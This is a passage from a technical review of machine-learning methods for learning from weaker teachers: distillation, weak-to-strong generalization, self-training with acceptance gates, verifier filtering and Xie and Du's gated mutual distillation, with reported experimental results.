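Yuan and colleagues then tried barely trained teachers. A ResNet18 stopped after one pass through the data had only 15.48% accuracy, but it still improved MobileNetV2 by 2.27 points, about 85% of the 2.67-point gain from the fully trained ResNet18. A ResNet50 stopped at 45.82% accuracy helped MobileNetV2 slightly more than the fully trained ResNet50 did.

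They explain this by comparing distillation with label smoothing, a standard way to keep a network from fitting its training labels too closely. Label smoothing replaces the hard label $q$ with a mixture,

$$q' = (1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha\,u,$$

where $u$ gives every class the same probability. At temperature 1, distillation trains the student on the same mixture with the teacher's distribution in place of $u$. A high temperature brings the teacher's distribution closer to $u$. On this account, a weak teacher helps largely because its soft labels stop the student from becoming overconfident, whatever they reveal about the images. Yuan and colleagues also replaced the teacher with a hand-made distribution that contained no information about which classes resemble each other, and got results comparable to ordinary distillation.

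The barely trained teacher's result doesn't settle whether smoothing explains the gains, because 15.48% is still fifteen times the accuracy of guessing among 100 classes, so the teacher's outputs held some information. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) argue in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* for a stricter test, in which distillation is useful only if the student does better than it would with label smoothing, which is simpler and needs no teacher. Yuan and colleagues used an easier test, measuring the gains above against networks trained without a teacher. If smoothing explains most of the benefit, a gate that excludes a weak teacher does deprive the strong model of an improvement, but an engineer can recover it through label smoothing with almost no extra work.

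### Weaker teachers in language-model pretraining

Overfitting is a less likely explanation when a model trains on each piece of text only once. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) tested weak teachers in that setting. Lu and Liu pretrained language models of four sizes, from 0.7 billion to 8 billion parameters, on web text chosen for its educational quality, and used them as frozen teachers. Each student trained on 50 billion tokens without repeats. The student's loss gave weight $\alpha$ to matching the teacher and $1-\alpha$ to matching the actual next token, and they tried six values of $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 1.

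The table compares their 8-billion-parameter student with the same model trained without a teacher. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The figures are percentage improvements, so a minus sign means the student did worse with the teacher.

| Teacher's parameters | Perplexity on held-out text from the training source | Perplexity on other kinds of text | Accuracy on 15 benchmarks |
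|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | −3.2% | +1.4% | −0.3% |
| 1.7 billion | −1.9% | +3.4% | +0.6% |
| 3.8 billion | −0.6% | +4.8% | +1.8% |
| 8 billion | +0.8% | +7.1% | +3.1% |

Every smaller teacher made the student worse at predicting the kind of text it had trained on and better at predicting other kinds. A validation gate would most naturally test the student on held-out text from the training source. Such a gate would have rejected the 3.8-billion-parameter teacher, even though that teacher improved the student on both of the other measures.

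The smaller teachers usually worked best with $\alpha$ at 0.2, the lowest value Lu and Liu tried, while the equal-sized teacher worked best at 0.4 or 0.5. The forecasting formula likewise gives a worse predictor less weight. The weakest teachers did not help at any weight. For example, a 0.7-billion-parameter model trained on only 10 billion tokens made a 1.7-billion-parameter student worse on all three measures.

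The gains are less certain than the losses. Each figure is the best of six runs with different values of $\alpha$, and Lu and Liu chose that run separately for each measure, using the same scores they report. This favours lucky runs, whereas a loss means that even the best of the six did worse than training without the teacher. Lu and Liu say that using one $\alpha$ for all three measures leads to the same conclusions, but the smallest improvements still deserve caution. The paper's best-known weak-teacher result is a 1.3% gain in benchmark accuracy, or about half a percentage point on an average of 40%, for a 1.7-billion-parameter student whose teacher was both smaller and less trained.

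### Small supervisors and no true labels

Experiments on weak-to-strong generalization take the true labels away from the student. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, at OpenAI, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used small language models as stand-ins for the people. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels alone. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on true labels, which gave them a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

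$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with the smallest supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered close to none of it with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when student and supervisor were closer in size. When predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, students usually recovered about 10%.

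"Weak" means small in this research, and a small supervisor that has trained on a task may score higher than a large student that hasn't. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The large students averaged 75.1% before training, and their small supervisors averaged 79.2%. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the students' average to 82.5%, and training on true labels would have raised it to 86.3%. Because the supervisors scored higher on average at the start, a validation gate would usually have allowed them to train the students. It would have blocked the training only after the students' scores had passed the supervisors'.

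The student's success is still surprising, because the training loss rewards it for copying every label, right or wrong. If it copied them all, it would recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues found that students copied the labels imperfectly. The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added 15 percentage points to the share of the gap recovered, but finding that moment requires true labels. Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

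To reduce copying of the supervisor's mistakes, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, an extra term that rewards the student for being sure of its own prediction even when the supervisor's label disagrees. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students copied fewer mistakes, but smaller students did slightly worse than with plain training. The term would also strengthen a student's own errors, so it depends on the student usually being right when it disagrees with the supervisor.

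### Why disagreement goes with improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned the link between disagreement and improvement into a theorem. They define the misfit as the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's after training, and prove that

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit}$$

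The proof represents each function the student could learn as a point. It requires these points to form a convex set, so that a mixture of any two members is also a member. Training picks the point in the set closest to the teacher. If the truth is also in the set, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, and rearranging gives the inequality. The set is convex if only the network's last, linear layer is trained. Charikar and colleagues also proved a version, with extra error terms, for a student that sees a limited number of examples and can only come close to the truth.

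The theorem compares the student with its teacher, while Xie and Du are concerned with how the student compares with its own earlier performance. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. But if the student's error was 0.05 before training, learning from that teacher may have quadrupled it without violating the theorem, even though the student still outperforms the teacher.

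Disagreeing with the teacher helps a student only where the teacher is wrong. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give an example in which the teacher is a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can learn this rule exactly, including its mistakes, and then does no better than the rule. A student that starts from a good representation of whole sentences cannot easily reproduce a wrong label without also mislabelling many similar reviews that the rule labelled correctly. It therefore corrects some of the rule's mistakes, and it can also judge reviews that contain neither word.

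Later work relaxes the assumptions or identifies other ways a student can improve on its teacher. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, connect improvement to misfit without requiring a convex set. They find improvement more likely when the student approximates the average of the teachers that training might have produced, since errors peculiar to one teacher then tend to cancel. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can compensate for a teacher with too little regularisation, and that it can learn a task's easy features from the teacher while using its own pretraining for the hard ones.

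Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) reach a less encouraging result in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. They assume that the student's earlier training and the weak labels are biased in different ways, and prove that training on a mixture of the two leaves an error that more data can't remove. Having the strong model rewrite the weak labels first doesn't remove it either. In their test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models. This doesn't contradict Charikar and colleagues, because a student with a permanent error can still outperform its teacher. But it means the favourable result depends on what the student already knows.

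Measurements on language models are consistent with the forecasting arithmetic about which pairs should do well. Before training, Goel and colleagues scored how similar each pair's mistakes were, correcting for the agreement expected by chance given the two models' accuracies. Students gained less when the mistakes were more alike, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflected differences in accuracy between the two models, and controlling for those weakened the correlation to −0.35. The remaining link is consistent with the idea that the models have complementary knowledge. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, students will gain less from weaker teachers.

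### Using the teacher's progress without copying the teacher

Recent methods for language models are meant to let a student learn from a small teacher without copying its answers. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that matching a weaker model directly holds the student to a less capable policy and damages the student's general ability. Its method adds the difference between a better and a worse small model to the student's own base model, and uses the result as the teacher.

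Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, go further and give the student no teacher to match. The student writes answers, and a verifier checks them. From the results, reinforcement learning computes a gradient $g$, the change in the student's token scores that should earn more reward. The small teacher has already been through such training, so comparing it with its earlier self shows which way its own scores moved. Call that direction $d$, scaled to length 1. The method then replaces $g$ with

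$$\tilde g = g + \lambda\,(d \cdot g)\,d$$

where $\lambda$ is normally 0.5. Suppose that there are only two scores, and that $d = (1, 0)$. A gradient of $(0.4, 0.3)$ becomes $(0.6, 0.3)$. A gradient of $(-0.4, 0.3)$ becomes $(-0.6, 0.3)$, so the student moves faster away from the teacher's direction when the verifier's results favour that. Where $g$ is zero, $\tilde g$ is zero too, which means that the teacher can speed up the student's learning but can't set a goal of its own. Because the opposing updates are less reliable early on, Park and colleagues phase in their amplification gradually.

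They compared this with three other methods, using teachers that were smaller than their students but started with higher scores. Each trained student's figure is an average over five points during training, so it reflects how fast the student learned as well as its final score.

| | Mathematics | Logic and puzzles | Code | Visual tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 38.7 | 44.7 | 38.2 | 67.7 |
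| Student before training | 26.0 | 5.0 | 27.7 | 54.8 |
| Verifier only | 39.4 | 41.8 | 35.8 | 64.4 |
| Matching the teacher only | 39.4 | 42.8 | 38.5 | 65.6 |
| Verifier and matching together | 44.0 | 44.4 | 36.3 | 64.7 |
| On-policy reverse distillation | 51.9 | 55.2 | 40.1 | 67.5 |

Students that only matched the teacher improved quickly, then levelled off near its score. Students trained with reverse distillation also improved quickly, but went on to surpass the teacher. Better teachers usually helped more, but even a poor one could help. On puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth, a teacher that solved only 29% helped its student reach about 88%, well above the score from training with the verifier alone.

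But the method can't help a student that never succeeds. If every answer to a question gets the same reward, the gradient is zero and there is nothing to amplify. Park and colleagues saw this with a 1.7-billion-parameter student. Most of its answers to the same puzzles were invalid, so the teacher had no effect on most questions.

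## Self-training, and accepting a new model only if it tests better

In self-training, a model trains on its own outputs, including its mistakes. An engineer can still test retrained models against the ones they would replace and discard those that do worse. This acceptance gate needs held-out examples with reliable answers, but not a second model.

### How a mistake becomes more confident

Hard pseudo-labels can reinforce a mistake in a single model, as they did with two models in the earlier example. Suppose a classifier assigns an unlabelled photo of a cat a probability of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat". The pseudo-label is then "dog", and three rounds of training at the same rate as in that example raise the probability of "dog" to 0.86, without any new information about the photo. The model may also become more likely to label similar cats as dogs.

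In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) use the term "confirmation bias" for what happens when a network fits its own wrong labels. Its confidence in those labels rises, and the errors become harder to correct.

Soft pseudo-labels don't have this effect by themselves. If the target is the model's own 0.6 and 0.4, the gradient is zero, because it is proportional to the difference between prediction and target. But such vague targets give the network little guidance, so Arazo and colleagues add a loss term that rewards concentrating the probability on one class. For the cat photo, this term pushes up the probability of "dog".

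Arazo and colleagues measured the damage on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With 4,000 labelled images, plain pseudo-labelling had an error of 11.40%, and adding mixup reduced it to 7.16%. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion, which makes it less confident in any single label. With only 500 labelled images, the error was 32.10% even with mixup. A training batch of 100 images then contains about one with a true label, so nearly all of the loss measures agreement with the network's own predictions. They therefore put a minimum number of labelled images into every batch.

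### Models that improve and then collapse

Self-training may still go wrong even when a verifier keeps wrong labels out of the loop. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained two Qwen-2.5 language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on competitive programming problems. Each model wrote programs, a grader ran them, and REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method, made the successful answers more likely. In one run with the larger model, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 training steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200.

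That was a single run. Lin also trained chains of ten 20-step campaigns, with five random seeds for each model size. Each campaign started from the model that the previous one had produced. Success fell less in these campaigns. The average campaign with the 7-billion-parameter model peaked at 34% and ended at 17%. At the end of the tenth campaign, success averaged 11.8% for the larger model and 4.9% for the smaller one.

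How serious the damage looks depends heavily on which problems are used for testing. On one held-out set of Python problems, the larger model solved 25.0% before training and 12.3% after five campaigns, while an untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved 37.7%. On another set, the models solved 41.5% after five campaigns, while the untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved 34.2%.

Lin attributes the collapse to over-optimisation. In this account, early training strengthens useful skills the model already has, but further training narrows it to a few patterns that happened to earn rewards, and it loses its initial variety of solutions. This differs from confirmation bias, since the rewards came from running the programs rather than from the model's own guesses. Lin's explanation is an interpretation, because the experiments tracked success rates, not variety. Penalising the model for moving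 away from a reference model didn't prevent the collapse. With a constant penalty, three successive 50-step campaigns ended at 7%, 10% and 8%, compared with 6%, 75% and 22% without one.

Lin tried to control the collapse with a transfer gate. After each campaign, the gate compares the final success rate with the campaign's peak. The comparison determines whether the next campaign reuses the training settings, tries them in a shorter run or rejects them. The next campaign starts from the peak version of the model. The full method also keeps a record of earlier campaigns and adjusts the gate's threshold when its predictions are wrong.

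For the smaller model, the full method raised the average at the end of the chain from 4.9% to 9.5%, with gains in four of the five seeds. For the larger model, the change from 11.8% to 13.8% was well within chance variation. In a shorter test with three campaigns, using no gate scored 22.5%, about the same as the full method (22.0%) and better than the gate without the adjustable threshold (15.7%).

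The gate acts too late, because it compares the final score with the peak only after the campaign is over. In the larger model's ungated campaigns, about 78% of the fall in success typically came in a single step, and success dropped below a third of its peak at around step 17 of 20. A simpler rule limited each campaign to three more steps than the previous one took to reach its peak. With this rule, the larger model reached 22.2%, but the smaller one reached only 8.2%.

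These figures describe the model at the end of the last campaign, even if that campaign ruined it. In one chain, the last campaign peaked at 35% and ended at zero. Comparing that final model with the one the campaign started from would have been enough to reject it.

### Testing each new model against its parent

With an acceptance gate, each round of self-training trains a candidate from the current model, tests both on held-out examples, and keeps the candidate only if it scores at least as well. Otherwise the next round starts again from the current model. The gate also protects the training data, because the model it keeps produces the examples for the next round.

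*Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated robot. The policy, the model that chooses the robot's movements, has 7 billion parameters and had seen one demonstration of each task. The tasks came from two suites of ten, LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Spatial, and the simulator marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The policy succeeded in about 60% of its attempts.

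Each round had three blocks of practice. In each block, the robot made eight attempts from each of 64 starting arrangements of objects, then trained on some of its successful attempts. Wang and colleagues chose this training method, called behaviour cloning, as a difficult case because they knew that repeating it made the policy worse.

The gate tested the candidate and its parent on the same 200 newly drawn arrangements, so neither could score higher just by getting easier ones. The comparison runs accepted every candidate. Both versions ran for six rounds with three seeds and the same training compute. The researchers then tested the surviving policies on 500 attempts from the benchmark's official starting arrangements and on 1,000 arrangements that neither training nor the gate had used.

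| Suite and test | Success with gate | Success without gate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, official | 57.4% | 43.8% | 13.6 |
| Goal, fresh | 59.2% | 43.7% | 15.5 |
| Spatial, official | 58.2% | 45.2% | 13.0 |
| Spatial, fresh | 60.8% | 52.4% | 8.4 |

The gated policy scored higher than the ungated policy for every seed on both suites and both tests. In one pair of runs on Spatial, the gate rejected the candidates from rounds 3 and 4, and the policy finished at 59.0% on the official test. The ungated run accepted candidates with similar scores, and its policy fell to 45.4%. Some additional ungated runs failed almost completely. One on Spatial ended at 1.2%, while the matching gated run ended at 55.1%. Another, on Goal, fell to 5.5%.

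The gated policies finished within about two points of where they started, so the gate prevented a loss but produced little improvement. Wang and colleagues conclude that a gate protects performance but can't repair a bad training program. When they let a language model rewrite the program, for instance by replacing behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning, success on fresh arrangements rose by a further 4.3 points on Goal and 3.6 on Spatial. This version trained two candidates per round instead of one, which may account for part of the gain.

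A gate also prevents less harm when the training program works. On Goal, Wang and colleagues ran 36 blocks of reinforcement learning with a gate only at the end. Over two seeds, the policies averaged 66% on fresh arrangements and 60% on the official ones. With the same seeds, policies trained for 36 blocks in twelve rounds, with a gate after each round, averaged 64% and 61%. The researchers did not design these runs to be compared, but the results don't suggest that testing after every round helped.

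### What got past the gate

Some policies declined even though the gate was working as intended. In one experiment, the robot trained for twelve rounds on attempts made by the original policy, which stayed frozen, while the gate required each candidate to match or beat its parent. Average success on the official test still fell by 5.8 points on Goal and 7.9 on Spatial, and one policy finished at 48.2%. This was probably due to chance, because the difference between a candidate's score and its parent's typically varied by 3.4 points from round to round. Slightly worse candidates could therefore pass, and small losses can add up over twelve rounds.

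In another run, the gate preserved a good policy, but that policy could no longer produce practice that was useful for learning. Wang and colleagues had extended some of their runs beyond six rounds under a more tolerant gate. In this one, success during practice fell from 58% to 32% in the first extra round, to 10% in the next, and to 3% by round 15, while the policy's score on the gate's test stayed near 65%. The test may have missed the decline because the robot chose its movements partly at random during practice but always took the most probable one during the test. From the second extra round on, the gate rejected all but one of the candidates.

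The strictness of the gate made little difference. The tolerant gate accepted a candidate that scored up to five points below its parent, as long as it was no more than five points below the original policy. After twelve rounds of reinforcement learning with three seeds, policies under the tolerant gate averaged between 0.3 and 1.7 points higher than policies under the strict one, depending on the suite and test. None of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. But this comparison used a sound training program, so we can't tell from it whether the same tolerance would be safe with behaviour cloning. Without the limit relative to the original policy, a policy could also lose five points in every round.

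### AlphaGo Zero kept the test and AlphaZero dropped it

DeepMind has trained game-playing programs by self-training both with and without a gate. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used one. Each new network played 400 games against the current best network and replaced it as the source of training games only if it won more than 55% of them. An equally strong network would have passed only about 2% of the time, so this gate was much stricter than the robot's.

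Its successor AlphaZero used a single network and updated it continually. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes the change as "omitting the evaluation step and the selection of best player". Without the gate, AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and AlphaGo Lee, an earlier Go program from DeepMind, after eight.

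AlphaZero's success shows that self-training can work very well without an acceptance gate. It doesn't show whether the gate helped AlphaGo Zero, because the two systems also differed in several other ways. AlphaZero's training data were also unusually reliable. The rules of the game determine who won, so the network's errors can't make the recorded result false. The network learns to imitate moves chosen by a search through possible continuations, and *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) explains that this search adds knowledge the network doesn't yet have. A classifier that labels its own photographs has no such search, and no rules that determine the correct label.

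### Checking the data instead of the model

A filter can act earlier than an acceptance gate, by removing bad examples before the model trains on them. This changes the theory of model collapse, the decline that can set in when models train repeatedly on generated data. In the formula from Vu and colleagues, sampling noise accumulates without limit if there are no real data in the mixture. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, add a verifier that accepts or rejects each generated example. They study linear regression, in which the model is a list of numbers $\theta$. The verifier has its own idea $\theta_c$ of what those numbers should be, and it accepts examples that are roughly consistent with it. After $k$ rounds,

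$$\mathbb{E}\|\theta_k-\theta_c\|^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\|\theta_0-\theta_c\|^2 + \text{sampling noise}$$

where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. If $\rho$ is 0.9, ten rounds reduce the first term to 12% of its original size. The noise also fades if the number of accepted examples keeps growing.

The model therefore converges towards what the verifier treats as correct, which may differ from the truth. A slightly biased verifier can improve a poor model at first but limit its improvement later. If the model started closer to the truth than the verifier, enough rounds of filtering will make it worse.

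Yi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a generator of handwritten digits that started from 500 real images. Its images deteriorated badly without filtering. When a verifier filtered them, the best version scored 21.17 after 40 rounds (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. The strongest verifier had trained on those 60,000 images, so its selections gave the generator information that the 500 images lacked. With verifiers trained on fewer images, progress stopped early or reversed.

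Even a verifier that knows the truth can be too strict. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) study a verifier that accepts an answer only if its error is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them. If training updates only some of the model's parameters, the final error can fall at first and then rise as the threshold gets tighter. When the model's answers contain little random variation, the verifier also tends to pick examples that the model already fits well and learns less from. If training runs for repeated rounds that update every parameter, and the threshold is small compared with the random variation, the contribution of the model's original error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round.

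### Averaging several models' labels

Both gates and filters need an outside source of correct answers. Without one, combining several models can at least reduce the effect of each model's mistakes. In *Trans-Encoder*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2021) trained language models to judge how similar two sentences are. Each model alternated between two forms, one that encodes the sentences separately and compares the results, and one that reads both together. Each form produced pseudo-labels for the other. Liu and colleagues observe that such a model "tends to reinforce its errors", so they trained two models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the average of their pseudo-labels.

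Liu and colleagues measured how well each model's ranking of sentence pairs matched people's judgements, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Across seven datasets, the smaller version of BERT scored 76.21 at the start, 78.65 after training on its own labels and 80.41 after training on the averaged labels. RoBERTa scored 76.10, 78.36 and 80.47 at the same stages. Averaging the final predictions of two separately trained models gave 80.03, slightly less than either jointly trained model scored alone. The method still used human labels, because Liu and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep using a labelled development set.

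As with the airline forecasts, averaging helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Averaging two equally good models halves the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only a tenth if the correlation is 0.8. When both models call the same cat a dog, the average is also "dog", and confirmation bias continues as it would with one model.

Averaging also weights both models equally, whatever their skill. Its benefits were less consistent on tasks that required a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether two questions were duplicates. Liu and colleagues suspect this was because one model was much better than the other at these tasks from the start.

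## Letting only the better-scoring model teach

An engineer can test two models on examples with known answers and let only the better one teach, instead of averaging a good model's labels with a poor model's. Researchers tried related tests on small classifiers long before Xie and Du built such a test into mutual distillation.

### Early tests in co-training

Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell's original form of co-training (1998) has two classifiers label examples for each other. It needs two separate descriptions of every example, such as the words on a web page and the words in the links that point to it, and each description has to be good enough to classify the example by itself. Goldman and Zhou (2000), in *Enhancing Supervised Learning with Unlabeled Data*, removed the need for two descriptions by using two different learning algorithms. Their method uses ten-fold cross-validation to decide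 how to label new examples. It divides the labelled examples into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until every part has been tested on.

In *Tri-training*, Zhou and Li (2005) objected that this is slow and that the estimates are unreliable when there are few labelled examples. They train three classifiers on different random samples of the labelled examples. When two classifiers agree on an unlabelled example, their answer becomes a pseudo-label for the third. To estimate how many of these pseudo-labels are wrong, the method counts how often those two classifiers are both mistaken on the labelled examples where they agree.

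A classifier trains on a new, larger batch of pseudo-labels only if the estimated error rate and the estimated number of wrong labels are both lower than in its previous batch. Suppose that the previous batch had 100 labels with an estimated error of 10%, so about 10 were wrong. A new batch of 150 labels could then have three outcomes:

| Estimated error | Wrong labels | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 9 | Accept the whole batch |
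| 8% | 12 | Keep 124 labels at random, about 9.9 of them wrong |
| 11% | 16.5 | Reject the batch |

The rule is stricter than the theory behind it. In Angluin and Laird's bound for learning from labels with random errors, the quality of a training set depends on $m(1-2\eta)^2$, where $m$ is the number of examples and $\eta$ is the share of wrong labels. Higher values are better. If the classifier also has 100 original examples with correct labels, the value is 162 with the previous batch, 204 with all 150 labels at 8% error, and 186 after trimming, so by this measure the 26 discarded labels would have helped.

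The strictness may be useful in practice, because the error estimate is probably too low. *Tri-Training* has no separate held-out set and measures error on the original labelled examples, which the classifiers also train on. Angluin and Laird also assume that labelling errors are independent, but classifiers trained on overlapping data tend to fail on the same kinds of example. *A new semi-supervised inductive transfer learning framework* (2021) reuses tri-training's conditions to choose the labels that two groups of three classifiers exchange.

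Tri-training never compares the teachers with the student, so a batch can pass even if the student is more accurate than the two classifiers that labelled it. Xie and Du let a model teach only if it scores better than the student.

### How Xie and Du's gate works

Xie and Du designed their method for neural architecture search, in which a program, rather than an engineer, looks for a good network design. They build on DARTS, which mixes many possible building blocks and multiplies each block's output by an adjustable number that is larger for blocks that matter more. When the search ends, the researchers stack copies of the resulting design into a larger network, train it from scratch and test it.

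Several learners search at once, usually two. Each has its own design and two sets of weights, which can be called its teaching weights $V$ and its learning weights $W$. The search repeats three steps:

1. Each learner updates its teaching weights on the training images.
2. The procedure compares the losses of the teaching weights on held-out images. In each pair of learners, the better one's teaching weights help train the other's learning weights. All learning weights also train on the true labels.
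3. Each learner tests its learning weights on the held-out images and adjusts its design to lower the loss.

In its pure form the gate is a switch. Learner $j$ teaches learner $k$ if $j$ has the lower validation loss, and otherwise it doesn't. A small change in the designs usually leaves a switch in the same position, so gradient-based training can't improve anything through it. Xie and Du therefore replace it with a hinge, which is zero when $j$ is no better than $k$ and otherwise equals the difference between their validation losses:

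$$\text{loss}_k = L^{\text{train}}(W_k) + \lambda \sum_{j \neq k} \max\big(0,\; L^{\text{val}}(V_k) - L^{\text{val}}(V_j)\big)\, D_{kj}$$

$D_{kj}$ measures how far learner $k$ disagrees with learner $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of teaching. If the validation losses are 0.70 and 0.90, the better learner teaches with a strength of 0.20 and the worse one doesn't teach. If the worse learner improves to 0.72, the strength drops to 0.02. Two equally good learners therefore teach each other nothing, even if they make different mistakes. This is a drawback, because two equally good copies of WRN-28-10 each gained more than a point from deep mutual learning.

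The teacher compares two random groups of five held-out images, without their labels, by how alike the images in each group are. It represents each image as a list of numbers, and a group's similarity is the lowest cosine similarity between any two of its images. The student learns to put the two groups in the same order, rather than to match the teacher's class probabilities. Suppose the teacher's similarities are 0.6 and 0.4. If the student's are 0.5 and 0.3, the teacher's difference times the student's is 0.04, which is above the required 0.01, so there is no penalty. If the student's are 0.3 and 0.5, the order is wrong and the product is −0.04. The penalty is the shortfall from 0.01, which is 0.05. Xie and Du argue that comparing groups captures the structure of a dataset better than matching predictions image by image.

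The method uses two sets of weights because training could close the gate if there were only one. The distillation term disappears when the learners have equal validation losses, so if the weights being trained also determine those losses, training can easily reduce the term by making them equal. When Xie and Du tried a single set, the learners reached the same validation loss around epoch 40, and teaching stopped.

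With P-DARTS, a later version of the search method, the single-set version had an error of 17.58% on CIFAR-100, and the full method had 15.82%. Ungated mutual distillation had 16.55%, so the single-set gate was worse than no gate. It was also worse than P-DARTS without any teaching, which had 17.43%. The flaw comes from training through the gate. An engineer could also avoid it by computing the scores separately and treating them as constants during each update.

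### How much of the improvement comes from the gate

Xie and Du's most direct evidence for collective failure comes from three learners. They first trained the learners independently and then trained the second set of models in several ways. One comparison, KDCL, is the shared-target method of Guo and colleagues. The figures are error rates in percent:

| | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
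| Independent training | 20.1 | 21.4 | 20.2 |
| Ungated mutual distillation | 20.8 | 21.3 | 21.0 |
| KDCL | 20.6 | 20.2 | 20.4 |
| Xie and Du's gated method | 18.2 | 18.6 | 18.3 |

As Xie and Du predicted, the two better learners got worse when the worst one, learner 2, could teach them. But they got worse by only 0.7 and 0.8 points, and learner 2 improved slightly. In the vicious circle that Xie and Du describe, the bad model also declines. These results look more like the averaging model, in which a weaker teacher improves while pulling the stronger models down. With KDCL, the three learners' average error was a little lower than with independent training.

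The gated result is harder to explain. Learner 1 began with the lowest error, so no other learner should have been teaching it at the start, yet its error fell by 1.9 points. A gate that only blocked harmful teaching would have left its error at about 20.1, so most of the improvement must have another cause. The ranking by validation loss may have differed from the ranking by error, or it may have changed during training. The method also lets each learner's design respond to the other learners' losses.

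The main experiments compare complete searches. The table gives errors on CIFAR-100 for DARTS and three later versions. Neural ensemble search, in the third column, looks for several designs at once without distillation.

| Search method | Single search | Ensemble search, no teaching | Ungated mutual distillation | Gated method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 20.52 | 18.32 | 18.37 | 17.61 |
| P-DARTS | 17.43 | 16.48 | 16.55 | 15.82 |
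| PC-DARTS | 17.01 | 16.36 | 16.38 | 15.89 |
| PR-DARTS | 16.48 | 16.59 | 16.35 | 16.05 |

Ungated distillation beat a single search every time, which would be surprising if it usually led to collective failure. But its advantage over ensemble search was close to zero except with PR-DARTS, so much of the gain may have come from searching for several designs at once. The gated method beat ungated distillation by 0.3 to 0.8 points, which is more than the variation between runs. Both methods with several learners took at least three times as much computation as a single search.

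The pattern was similar on ImageNet, where a design from DARTS had an error of 26.1%, compared with 24.7% for ungated distillation and 24.3% for the gated method.

Ungated teaching did much more harm on NAS-Bench-201, a standard benchmark for architecture search. DrNAS, another search method, reached 94.36% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.51% on CIFAR-100 by itself, 90.58% and 68.96% with ungated distillation, and 94.83% and 74.25% with the gated method. The drops with ungated distillation are the largest losses from ungated teaching in the paper, but bad teaching can't be the only cause, because ensemble search, which involves no teaching, also lowered DrNAS's accuracy, to 87.55% on CIFAR-10 and 70.48% on CIFAR-100. Something about combining DrNAS with several learners may have lowered accuracy in both cases.

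Xie and Du also tested designs from four search spaces on which DARTS tends to fail. In one of these spaces, on CIFAR-100, DARTS had an error of 29.93%, ungated distillation 29.53% and the gated method 22.32%. Across the four spaces and two datasets, ungated distillation did better than DARTS in seven of the eight cases, mostly by small amounts. It did not cause the failures or repair them. The gated method did repair them, but DARTS−, a modified search with no teaching, also largely repaired them, with an error of 23.26% in the same case.

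All these comparisons change two things at once: whether there is a gate, and what one model transfers to the other. The gated method transfers group similarities, while ungated mutual distillation transfers predictions, which Xie and Du call pseudo-labels. Their ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes) was meant to isolate the gate. But it replaced the training objective in step 2 with that of mutual distillation, which again removed both the gate and the group similarities.

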